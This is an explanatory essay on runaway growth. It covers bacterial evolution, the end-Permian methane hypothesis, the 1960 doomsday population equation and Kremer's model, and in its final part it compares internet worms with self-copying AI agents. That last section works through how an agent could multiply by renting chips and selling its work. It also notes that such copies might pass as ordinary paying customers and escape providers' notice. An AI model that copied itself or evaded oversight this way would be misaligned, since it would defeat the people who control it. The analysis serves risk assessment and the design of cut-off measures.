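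To find out why this took so long, Blount revived bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. None of 8.4 × 10¹² cells of the ancestral strain gained the ability. Of 270 strains from various generations, 13 produced citrate-eating mutants, and all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later. Earlier mutations must have made the ability more likely to evolve. In the ancestor, the chance of gaining it was at most 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation. A flask produces roughly 5 × 10⁸ new cells a day, so even at that rate a mutant would appear only about once in 15 years, and would then have to survive transfers that discard 99% of the population.

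*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) identified the mutation that finally let the bacteria use citrate when oxygen was present. The bacteria already had a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but it was inactive in those conditions. A copying error duplicated the stretch of DNA containing the gene and placed one copy next to a genetic switch that works when oxygen is present.

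At first this change barely helped the bacteria. When the team engineered it into a related strain, the cells took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to begin growing on citrate, but in the main experiment the next transfer always comes within 24 hours. The engineered cells still had a 1% advantage over competing cells. Later mutations added more copies of the new arrangement, as many as nine in one strain, and the bacteria could then switch from glucose to citrate quickly enough to take over the flask.

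The weak early form also had to avoid being outcompeted. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, argue that it could do so only after competition had subsided. Early in the experiment, rivals were still gaining large improvements in their use of glucose, which would have outweighed a small advantage. The slowdown in ordinary improvement may have given an unusual innovation time to develop. Even so, the other eleven populations had not acquired the ability by generation 70,000.

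This delay, like the long wait for phosphorus, is a poor guide to how quickly a designer could do the same thing. Blount describes how researchers in 1998, five years before the flask turned cloudy, enabled a different strain of *E. coli* to eat citrate by adding many active copies of the transporter gene. Natural selection cannot favor mutations for a benefit they will only provide later, so the early mutations in the flask had to arise by chance or spread because of some other benefit.

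### Why the population levelled off again

Citrate runs out too. If the bacteria could make as many cells from a molecule of citrate as from one of glucose, the new ceiling would be

(139 + 1,700) / 139 ≈ 13

times the old one. Reaching it would take only 3.7 extra doublings, fewer than the bacteria complete in a day. The actual increase in cell numbers was smaller than this, partly because the bacteria use citrate inefficiently. The transporter exchanges citrate for other carbon compounds, so the cell loses some carbon with each molecule that it takes in.

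Further evolution did not easily remove this handicap. Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, let twelve citrate-eating populations evolve for 2,500 generations in a solution that contained citrate but no glucose. On balance, the bacteria evolved to grow faster and start growing sooner. But cell death was high in both the original strains and their descendants, and some evolved strains competed worse than their ancestors. Barrick calls citrate "their own private nutrient" in Michigan State University's *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* (2025), but having exclusive access to it did not make the bacteria good at using it.

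The innovation raised the maximum population size once, by a limited amount, and the population soon reached the new maximum. Growth could continue only if the maximum kept rising. One explanation for the largest known mass extinction involves microbes whose own growth kept raising their maximum population size.

### Methane and the end-Permian extinction

About 252 million years ago, at the end of the Permian period, more than 90% of marine species and 75% of land species disappeared. Rothman, Fournier and colleagues (2014), in *Methanogenic burst in the end-Permian carbon cycle*, proposed that an evolutionary change in *Methanosarcina*, a group of microbes that produce methane, set off the extinction. Some members of the group can make methane from acetate, which other microbes release as they break down dead organic matter. They do this efficiently because an ancestor acquired genes from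 a bacterium, probably one that digested cellulose. The first step takes half as much energy as it does in other microbes that make methane from acetate.

According to the hypothesis, the sea floor held a huge store of organic matter that microbes had been unable to use quickly. Once *Methanosarcina* could consume acetate efficiently, decay sped up and released large amounts of methane into the sea. Reactions with oxygen and sulfate turned the methane into carbon dioxide, which made the water more acidic. These reactions also left less oxygen for animals.

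In the team's model, A is the total methane produced so far, K is the ceiling on the microbial population, and β is the rate at which each microbe makes methane. Microbes reproduce so quickly by geological standards that the population is always at its ceiling:

dA/dt = βK

The methane also enlarges the microbes' habitat, because they live where oxygen and sulfate are scarce and the methane helps to use up both:

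K = k₀ + k₁A

Here k₀ is the original ceiling and k₁ is the amount by which each unit of methane raises it. If β is constant, methane production grows exponentially even though the population never drops below its ceiling. Rothman and colleagues assume that β rises with A as well, since warming, further evolution or better access to nutrients could make each microbe more productive. Combining the equations gives

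dA/dt = a₀ + a₁A + a₂A²

where a₀, a₁ and a₂ are constants. The squared term makes the growth singular, and near the critical date the total is proportional to 1 divided by the time remaining. The growth must still stop when the organic matter or an essential nutrient runs out, but until then the population raises its own ceiling.

### Evidence from carbon, genes and nickel

Organic matter contains relatively little carbon-13, a heavy form of carbon. In rocks at Meishan in China, the ratio of carbon-13 to ordinary carbon fell by about 7 parts per thousand over roughly 100,000 years just before the extinction, slowly at first and then faster. Rothman and colleagues calculated how much carbon from organic matter must have entered the sea to cause this, and concluded that the added amount grew at least exponentially and probably faster. A rock core from the Austrian Alps gave a similar curve.

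The acceleration is the team's main argument against a volcanic source. After one enormous eruption, the sea would absorb carbon dioxide at a declining rate, and gas from many independent vents would add carbon at a roughly steady rate. But the shape of the curve depends on how fast the sediment built up, which the team assumed was constant between two dated layers at Meishan. If sediment accumulated more slowly towards the end, the true acceleration was weaker. The logarithmic plots also cover only about a thirtyfold increase, or five doublings, which makes it hard to distinguish exponential growth from faster growth.

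The genetic evidence is less precise. Rothman and colleagues compared 50 genomes and estimated that the last common ancestor of the acetate-using *Methanosarcina* lived 240 million years ago, give or take 41 million. This 82-million-year range includes the extinction, but the most intense phase of the extinction lasted less than 20,000 years. *Potential Role of Acetyl-CoA Synthetase (acs) and Malate Dehydrogenase (mae)* (2015) argues from other genetic comparisons that microbes were capable of releasing large amounts of methane long before the extinction. In that case, the innovation would have made the growth possible, but a change in the microbes' surroundings would have set it off.

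An increase in nickel could have been that change. Methane-producing microbes need nickel for an essential enzyme, and it has probably been scarce in sea water for the past two billion years. At Meishan, the team found that nickel concentrations before the sharp change in carbon were typically at least twice as high as afterwards, and up to seven times as high at their peak. The nickel probably came from huge volcanic eruptions in Siberia, although chemical reactions within the sediment might also have concentrated it. If the eruptions supplied it, the microbes needed both a new ability and an end to the nickel shortage.

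### The volcanic explanation

Most accounts of the extinction start with the Siberian eruptions. *Nickel isotopes link Siberian Traps aerosol particles to the end-Permian mass extinction* (2021) describes them as the widely proposed primary trigger and lists ways they could have killed organisms, including global warming, ocean acidification, loss of oxygen and toxic metals. It treats the microbial methane burst as a hypothesis.

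The eruptions could also account for the carbon. *Global nickel anomaly links Siberian Traps eruptions* (2017) suggests that magma released carbon, possibly as methane, when it met carbon-rich sediments, and mentions methane-producing microbes as a possible additional source. *High temperature methane emissions from Large Igneous Provinces* (2022) estimates that heat from the Siberian magma could have produced more than 10,000 billion tonnes of methane, containing about 7,500 billion tonnes of carbon. Rothman and colleagues calculate that their microbial explanation requires 7,000 to 14,000 billion tonnes of carbon. The volcanic estimate is rough because it extrapolates from a smaller volcanic region in China, but it suggests that the eruptions could have released enough carbon without microbes.

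The best remaining argument for the microbes is the shape of the carbon curve. That argument is weakened because a series of eruptions could also speed up. However, more than a third of the lava erupted after the extinction, so carbon dioxide from the eruptions is unlikely to have been the only cause.

In *Methane-producing microbes may be responsible for the largest mass extinction* (2014), Rothman acknowledges that no single line of evidence can prove what happened, but argues that the lines of evidence are much more powerful together. Even combined, they are limited, because volcanism could explain both the nickel and the source of the carbon, and the genetic date is too imprecise to settle the matter. The eruptions are the better-supported trigger, and the microbes may have made the damage worse. If the microbes turn out to have played little part, the equations will still show how a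 population could keep raising the limit on its own size, but the end-Permian extinction will no longer be evidence that one ever did so on a global scale.

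## Human population and the doomsday equation of 1960

People have certainly raised the limit on their own numbers on a global scale, though it is uncertain whether microbes ever did. Farming, irrigation and fertiliser each allowed the Earth to feed more people. For long stretches, population estimates by historians and demographers fit nearly the same equation as the proposed methane burst, in which growth depends on the square of the amount already there.

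The best-known version of the equation comes from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper by three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. If growth continued to follow the curve, the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist, was a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves.

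### The curve and its date

With t as the year, the formula for the population is

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

In 1960, 66.87 years remained until the doomsday date. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives about 64, so the formula gives a population of 2.8 billion, about 8% below the actual 3.0 billion. For 2020, with 6.87 years left, the formula gives 27 billion, but the actual population was 7.8 billion.

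Because the power is so close to 1, the predicted population doubles each time the number of years left before doomsday halves. In *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, Shendruk (2026) calculates that, under the equation, the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

The formula matched the historical estimates with a typical error of 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his own time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. The exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, points out in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). Cohen also notes that the 1960 paper gives an error of plus or minus five and a half years.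 The predicted date could therefore fall anywhere from 2021 to 2032, and even this range assumes that the equation would stay true.

Even if nobody had wanted a smaller family, human biology would have kept the population from following the equation all the way to its end date. Suppose that a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age, that each has a baby every year, and that nobody dies. The population then grows by 25% a year. The equation requires faster growth than this from late 2022, when it gives a population of 46 billion. This biological limit would therefore have taken effect only after the population had reached fifteen times its 1960 size. Spread evenly over the Earth's land, 46 billion people would be only about as crowded as people in Japan are now, although the paper warns that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but will "be squeezed to death".

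### More people, more ideas

In the logistic equation, each additional individual makes life harder for the rest. Von Foerster and colleagues thought this was true of fruit flies in a bottle but might be false of people, who can communicate and form coalitions against nature. They suggested that a larger population might cooperate better, live better and so grow faster, but they did not explain in detail what the cooperation produced.

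The economist Michael Kremer supplied a more specific mechanism. In the simple model that Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, presents, people produce ideas, and ideas allow the land to support more people. Let A be the level of technology, N the population and y the income per person. Land is fixed, so each additional person reduces income:

y = A / N^β

Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that whenever income per person rises above a certain level, the population grows until income falls back to that level. The population N is then proportional to A^(1/β), where A is the level of technology and β is the share of income that goes to landowners. Kremer suggests about one third as a generous value for β. With that value, doubling A supports eight times as many people.

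Each person also has the same small chance of inventing something. An invention costs no more to make if a billion people use it than if a thousand do, so technology improves in proportion to the number of potential inventors:

(1/A) dA/dt = gN

Here g is research productivity per person. Combining the two steps gives

dN/dt = (g/β)N²

which is singular growth, and almost exactly the doomsday equation.

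Kremer tested this on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. If technology improved at a pace unrelated to population, larger populations would not grow faster in percentage terms. The estimates for early periods are very rough, but three other sets of figures gave a similar pattern. Growth averaged less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600.

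Such a correlation could arise if something else drove both population and technology, so Kremer also looked at places that had lost contact with one another. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the land routes between them. Under the model, regions with more land, and so more people, should have advanced faster. In 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas came next, with 0.36, followed by mainland Australia, with 0.026. Tasmania, with at most a few thousand people, had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. If the ranking were unrelated to size, the five regions would have had a 1 in 120 chance of falling in this order.

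The comparison covers only five regions, which differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in size. When Kremer set the model to match the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, less than a sixth of the density he used. The comparison is better evidence that population helps technology than that the equation is exact.

Other researchers have found that no single curve fits all of history. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds roughly exponential growth until 3000 BC, then a gradual acceleration, and then an abrupt quadrupling of the speed of growth around 1700. Yakovenko attributes the quadrupling to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a similar equation, with random shocks added, to the value of everything the world produces.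 When Roodman used only the data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories. Ideas may have driven the loop, but it seems to have sped up greatly once people found a new source of energy.

Population growth can be singular, meaning it reaches infinity at a finite date, without being exactly proportional to the square of the population. Roodman makes this point in the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, replying to a paper by Ben Garfinkel, who rejects the claim that the growth rate has been proportional to size. Suppose the percentage growth rate is proportional to N^B, where N is the population. Kremer's simple model has B = 1, and exponential growth has B = 0. Any value above zero produces singular growth, so disproving B = 1 does not rule it out.

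### When the population left the curve

Published accounts disagree about when the equation failed. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts the start of the divergence between the equation and actual population within a few years of 1960. According to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), the divergence was evident from the late 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the projections became inaccurate only around 1993.

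These dates are compatible because the growth rate diverged from the formula long before the total population did. The table compares the formula with the population figures Kremer used.

| Decade | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, actual | Population at end, formula | Population at end, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1.6% | 2.0% | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 1970s | 1.9% | 1.9% | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
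| 1980s | 2.4% | 1.8% | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |

Roodman puts the peak growth rate at 2.1% a year, in 1968, so the equation stopped describing population growth at about that time. But the population had risen above the equation's prediction in the 1960s, and it stayed above it until the mid-1990s. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists a 1987 note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The note was correct about the total, although growth had begun to slow almost twenty years earlier.

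Moving the date has not fixed the equation. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, moved it to 2052, give or take ten years, while acknowledging that the growth rate had already peaked. Yakovenko replaced the infinite population with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. But DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, cites United Nations figures that put the current population at about 8.3 billion. Yakovenko used World Bank data, which run slightly lower, but the population is still growing, and the peak will probably be higher and later than Yakovenko's curve predicts.

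### Falling fertility

Growth slowed because people had fewer children. Hart (2026) reports in *News just in* that women had five children on average in 1960 and now have 2.2. Yearly births fell from 32 to 16 per thousand people. Demographers call the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition. Famine did not cause this slowdown, although many people in the 1960s expected it to end the population boom, and hunger still affects hundreds of millions.

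Kremer's fuller model explains why the loop might break itself. The simple version assumes that population responds instantly to better technology, but people can reproduce only so fast. In the fuller model, technology improves faster and faster until it outruns population growth, and income per person starts to rise. At low incomes, extra money keeps more children alive. At high incomes, it tends to reduce births, partly because parents who could earn more give up more income by spending time on children, and partly because they invest more in each child's education.

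Income is only part of the explanation, since people also need the means to limit their families. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) describes a letter in von Foerster's papers from a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had read about the doomsday article in *Time*. She had two teenage daughters and was pregnant again in middle age. She told him that overpopulation would soon come under control if women could have only the children they wanted. But doctors offered "half safe" birth control, she wrote, and the law gave women no other choice. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly. Population growth over the next sixty years fit her explanation better than his equation.

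Lower fertility ended the acceleration, but the population kept growing because large generations of young people were still having children and death rates were falling. The world's population has risen from three billion in 1960 to more than eight billion. Hart gives a projected peak of 10.3 billion towards the end of this century. The acceleration ended without a catastrophe, but only after the population had become large enough to alter the climate. Yakovenko finds that carbon dioxide in the air rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000.

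### Did the authors expect a limit?

The approaching date, in autumn 2026, prompted several retrospectives. *Science* published one by Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Luis Rocha (2026) credits Birchenall with recalling the model's originality, successes and eventual failure, but thinks the article overlooks the joke. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, says that von Foerster never believed in the date and wanted to show that extrapolating from a fixed equation is hopeless when the system can adapt. Rocha adds that von Foerster also wanted people to control population growth before the planet's finite resources limited it.

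The 1960 paper supports Rocha on the second point. It proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. This would require cutting the birth rate to about half, which is roughly how far it has since fallen. But the authors expected the mechanism to be extraordinarily difficult to establish, and they mentioned measures including legislation and heavy taxes on large families. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is a fair criticism of the equation, in which growth per person can only rise. The paper did consider smaller families, but as something society would have to arrange. In most countries couples made the change themselves, though some governments pushed them, at times by force.

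### Could AI restore the loop?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, popularised an argument in 2019 that the loop could start again. For most of history, extra wealth fed more people, some of whom had new ideas. Since the demographic transition, extra wealth has gone into comfort, schooling and machinery instead. Machines such as combine harvesters replace many farm workers but don't come up with new ideas. If AI systems could do research, wealth would again produce more researchers, and their discoveries would create more wealth to pay for more AI systems. The systems would not have to be more intelligent than people, because the human loop accelerated for thousands of years with no comparable improvement in individual brains.

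Economic history since 1960 is consistent with this argument. Roodman finds that world output has grown more slowly and steadily since 1990 than the earlier acceleration would predict. That should happen if faster growth depended on a faster-growing supply of inventors, but also if ideas became harder to find, as Thorstad argues they have.

Kremer's general model shows how much difficulty the loop could tolerate. He replaces the equation for ideas with

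dA/dt = gN^ψ A^φ

where ψ measures how much additional people add to research and φ measures how much existing technology helps or hinders the next invention. The exponent B in the population's growth rate is then

B = ψ − β(1 − φ)

If every invention adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage, φ is 0. With ψ at 1 and β at one third, B is two thirds, and growth is still singular. Ideas can become much harder to find without stopping the acceleration, because in a farming economy a modest improvement in technology supports many more people.

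The numbers may differ for AI. How many more AI researchers an improvement can fund depends on the cost of chips and electricity, and improvements in AI research may get harder to find at a different rate. The systems would also have to do nearly all of the work, because any step that still needed human judgement or a slow experiment could become a bottleneck. Finally, the wealth from AI would have to fund further research, so profits paid to shareholders would contribute only to the extent that the shareholders reinvested them.

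That last condition suggests one counterpart to falling fertility. Richer parents stopped using most of their additional wealth to have more children, and the owners of AI systems might likewise spend their profits rather than reinvest them, or use their chips for entertainment and customer service. However, higher pay for skilled work reduced births because raising children meant giving up more income, while higher pay for research gives the owner of an AI system a stronger reason to run another copy of it.

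Restraint would also have to be widespread. If most companies stopped reinvesting and one continued, that company would account for a growing share of the total. Families who keep having many children would in principle also become a growing share of the population, but more slowly, because a human generation lasts about 25 years, while a new copy of a program can start work as soon as a chip is available.

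A deliberate limit, more like the peoplo-stat, could apply to everyone. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought the exact population level mattered less than having a way to hold it constant. For AI, governments or companies would need to be able to measure and restrict how much research the systems did. Nobody had to build such a system for the human population, because growth slowed through millions of separate decisions over several decades. Fertility has fallen by more than half since 1960, and the population has gone through only about one and a half doublings in that time. If the number of AI researchers doubled every year, a change of habits that took as long would come after more than sixty doublings, so some other limit would have to act first.

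## Programs that copy themselves: internet worms and AI agents

The best measurements of how fast software can multiply come from internet worms, programs that spread from one computer to another without anyone's help. Two of them, Code Red in 2001 and Slammer in 2003, spread worldwide while researchers were recording internet traffic. Both followed a logistic curve for much of their growth.

### Code Red and Slammer

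The Code Red worm began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July 2001. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, counted 359,104 infected computers in roughly 13 hours. The number doubled about every 37 minutes at first, more slowly than *E. coli* multiplies when it has plenty of nutrients. Growth was exponential from 11:00 until 16:30, and at the peak the worm was infecting more than 2,000 new computers a minute. Growth then slowed as vulnerable machines became scarce and owners repaired or disconnected infected ones.

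Logistic growth is fastest at half the ceiling, where the rate is kK/4. For a doubling time of 37 minutes and a ceiling of 359,000, this gives about 1,700 computers a minute, fairly close to the observed peak. Moore and Shannon also found that a logistic model fit reasonably well, except near the top. The fit there is hard to judge because their best monitor stopped receiving data at 16:30, just as the spread was peaking. The worm's author had also programmed it to stop spreading at midnight. Growth was already slowing by then, but some vulnerable machines remained, so the true ceiling was higher than the final count.

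Slammer, also called Sapphire, appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimate that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute, give or take a second. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of the vulnerable computers, and it infected at least 75,000 in all. (The team equates the doubling time with a rate of seven new infections a minute per infected computer. If each new copy started spreading at once, that rate would give a doubling time nearer six seconds.)

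Going from one computer to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, or less than two and a half minutes at Slammer's initial pace. A logistic curve with the same early growth would have reached 90% of its ceiling in under three minutes. The actual spread took longer because the worm's traffic clogged the network. After about three minutes, newly infected computers were competing with earlier ones for the remaining capacity. The logistic model fits the traffic data extremely well up to that point, where the traffic abruptly levels off.

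The number of vulnerable computers limited how many machines the Slammer worm could infect, and network capacity limited how fast it could spread. Slammer spread about 260 times faster than Code Red but probably infected fewer machines, so its speed did not predict its final size.

Network operators responded quickly by ordinary standards, and many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion, but an hour is more than 400 of the worm's doubling times, and it had already infected almost every computer it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could act fast enough. A fix that Microsoft had released about six months earlier did reduce the number of infections, because every owner who installed it slightly reduced the number of computers the worm could infect.

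Slammer overloaded networks and put database servers out of action, which led to cancelled flights, failed cash machines and interference with elections, even though it contained no instructions to damage anything. As with the oxygen from cyanobacteria, the harm came from a by-product, before the population reached its ceiling.

### What a copy of an AI agent needs

An AI agent uses an AI model to carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing and testing software. AI companies and public institutes test whether agents can copy themselves, but an agent that can copy its own files may still have nowhere to run them.

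Slammer was 376 bytes long, about the length of a few sentences. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model tested in *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025), has 670 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At one byte each, they take up 670 gigabytes, nearly two billion times as much as Slammer.

To run at a useful speed, a model of this size has to fit into the fast memory of specialised chips. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the capacity of three Nvidia chips: 80 gigabytes for the H100, 141 for the H200 and 180 for the B200. DeepSeek R1's parameters alone would need nine H100s, five H200s or four B200s, and the model needs more memory for the data it is processing. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 could fit on a single H100, but it is a weaker model and would probably find less paid work.

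Many agents can share one installation of a model. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a test of how many coding agents a system can serve at once at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* lists 57.5 agents per chip for the newer GB300 and 1.4 for the H200. According to NVIDIA, the model was DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the GB300s were linked in a group of 72. Such a group could serve about 4,100 agents. The cost per agent would be low only for someone who could pay for the whole group and keep it busy. Below, a "copy" means one installation of the model together with all the agents it serves.

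The world has enough chips for a very large number of copies. Chip-makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and perhaps 16 million were in operation, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts a chip as two H100s if it can perform twice as many 8-bit operations a second. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth of computing capacity at 2.6 times in a year, which would bring the total to about 50 million by the end of 2026. If each copy needed the equivalent of eight H100s, the world's chips could then hold about six million copies.

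But nearly all of those chips are already used for other things. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to other companies' models and to uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

Internet worms ran on other people's computers, which had capacity to spare, and the worms' creators paid nothing for it. Owners of AI chips would find such use harder to ignore. An owner who could rent out eight chips at $2.50 an hour each would lose $14,400 in 30 days if an unauthorized program occupied them, and would have a strong reason to find it. An AI agent might occasionally steal computing time, but one that needed millions of chips for long periods would probably have to pay for them.

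### A budget for copying

Suppose that a copy rents eight chips at $2.50 an hour, so that it costs $14,400 for a month of 720 hours. The budget is invented, but the price is realistic. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists H100s at between $1.49 and $6.98 an hour, or roughly $8,600 to $40,200 a month for eight. (Eight H100s would be slightly too small for DeepSeek R1, but eight H200s would hold it easily.)

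Suppose also that each copy earns 10% more than it costs. It takes in $15,840 a month and makes a profit of $1,440. Ten copies can then pay the first month's rent for an eleventh, which covers its own rent from then on. If all profit buys further copies, the number after t months is

N(t) = N₀(1 + m)^t

Here N₀ is the starting number and m is the monthly profit as a share of cost. The doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + m), or about 7.3 months when m is 0.1. A single copy would start a little more slowly than this, because it couldn't rent a tenth of a set of chips and would have to save for ten months before adding a second copy.

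The result depends heavily on the profit margin:

| Monthly profit, as a share of cost | Doubling time | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | never doubles | none |
| 1% | 5.8 years | 1.1 times |
| 5% | 14 months | 1.8 times |
| 10% | 7.3 months | 3.1 times |
| 25% | 3.1 months | 15 times |
| 50% | 1.7 months | 130 times |
| 100% | 1 month | 4,096 times |

For scale, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, enough to pay for about 230,000 copies. Growing from one copy to that many takes nearly 18 doublings, or about 11 years at a 10% margin, two and a half years at 50%, and a year and a half at 100%.

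At a margin of 10% a month, the copies would multiply 3.1 times a year while the world's computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so their share of the world's chips would grow only slowly. With a margin below about 8.3% a month, that share would shrink even as their number rose.

Payment terms also affect how fast the copies multiply. If the provider wanted payment in advance or customers paid late, a copy might have to cover three months' rent before any money came in. A 10% margin would then add only 3.3% more copies a month, and the doubling time would rise to 21 months. Some providers do ask for payment in advance, such as Amazon, which IntuitionLabs describes as selling prepaid blocks of time at $47.757 an hour for eight H100s.

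Nobody knows what margin a self-copying agent could earn, and it would depend heavily on what the agent charged. On the test figures above, eight H200s could serve about 11 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro. At the invented rent, the copy would break even if each agent earned $1.82 an hour around the clock. At $1.50 an hour, it would lose money every month. At $5 an hour, it would take in $39,600 a month, a margin of 175% over the rent, and the number of copies would double in three weeks.

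Five dollars an hour is far less than skilled office work costs in rich countries, so an agent that could do such work well might multiply very quickly at first. This is the strongest reason to take the possibility seriously. But for that growth to last, the price of such work would have to stay high despite competition, including from the companies that build AI models.

### When the work runs out

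A self-copying AI agent that sells its work must compete with established companies, which sell the same kind of work and often have better hardware. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median price of $5.45 an hour for the newest generation of chips in November 2026. If a GB300 rented for that much and served 57.5 agents, each agent would cost about ten cents an hour, compared with $1.82 for the copy on H200s. The comparison is rough, because the median covers several kinds of chip and the $1.82 is based on the invented rent. Still, a company with the newest chips could make a profit at a price too low to cover the copy's costs.

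The self-copying agent could also rent the newest chips. But a linked group of 72 would cost about $283,000 a month at the same price, and the agent would need enough customers to keep thousands of agents busy.

Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI models' output appears to be growing much faster than supply. This helps anyone selling an agent's work, but it also drives up the cost of renting chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the rental price of an H100 rose by 40% as customers rushed to find chips. In the invented budget, the same increase would raise the monthly cost from $14,400 to $20,160, and a copy that still earned $15,840 would lose $4,320 a month. To keep growing, it would have to pass most of the increase on to its customers.

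Its earnings would also fall if it kept using the same model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites research showing that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. Once newer models could do the same job for less, customers would expect to pay less. A drop of just over 9% in earnings would eliminate a 10% margin. The copies would therefore have to keep switching to better models, either by obtaining someone else's or by developing their own.

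Self-copying agents are also limited by the quality of their work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six leading models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Agents can sell imperfect work, but usually for less, and someone may have to check it. As models improve, self-copying agents will be able to do more kinds of work, but so will all their competitors.

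There could soon be many competitors. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents could run on the chips made from 2025 to 2027. They based the number of chips on expected shipments of high-speed memory, which currently limits chip production. With today's most capable models, the chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once. If these agents worked day and night, they would put in as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

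Customers may not want so much work at today's prices. Li and Bye calculate that using only a fifth of the computing power to serve paying customers would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. The leading developers' revenue has recently grown fivefold a year, and at that rate would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grew faster than that, prices would fall or some of the capacity would go unsold. A glut would lower the rent on chips for the copies and their rivals alike, so the copies would gain no advantage.

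Such a market could stop the growth if each additional copy lowered every copy's monthly earnings by, say, 14.4 cents. The first copies would make a 10% profit. At 5,000 copies the profit would be 5%, and at 10,000 it would be zero, because earnings would have fallen to $14,400, the cost of running a copy. Because the profit margin falls linearly as the number of copies rises, the growth follows a logistic curve. A hundred copies would take about four years to become 5,000, and nearly two more to reach 9,000. A market ten times larger would delay the levelling-off by only about two years.

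The 10,000 copies would still cover their rent and keep running, so competition would protect people only if 10,000 copies were too few to do serious harm.

### Cutting off the copies

Cloud providers could keep the number of copies below the market's limit by refusing to rent to them. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Even Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their chips from cloud companies. About 72% of new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, so a single government could regulate most of the owners.

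If providers shut down a fraction d of the copies each month, the population multiplies by (1 + m)(1 − d). Growth stops when

d = m / (1 + m)

Providers could stop the growth by shutting down one copy in eleven each month at a 10% margin, or half of them at a 100% margin. Either would be much easier than stopping Slammer the same way, which would have required disinfecting half of the infected computers every 8.5 seconds. When growth depends on monthly rent and paying customers, people have time to investigate a suspicious account, consult other companies and act.

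Providers would first have to recognise the copies. A self-copying agent that paid its bills and did ordinary work might look like any other customer, and providers have little commercial reason to question a customer that pays. The current shortage of chips makes it easier to turn such an agent away, because the provider could easily find another customer. The lost rent would matter more if there were a glut of chips.

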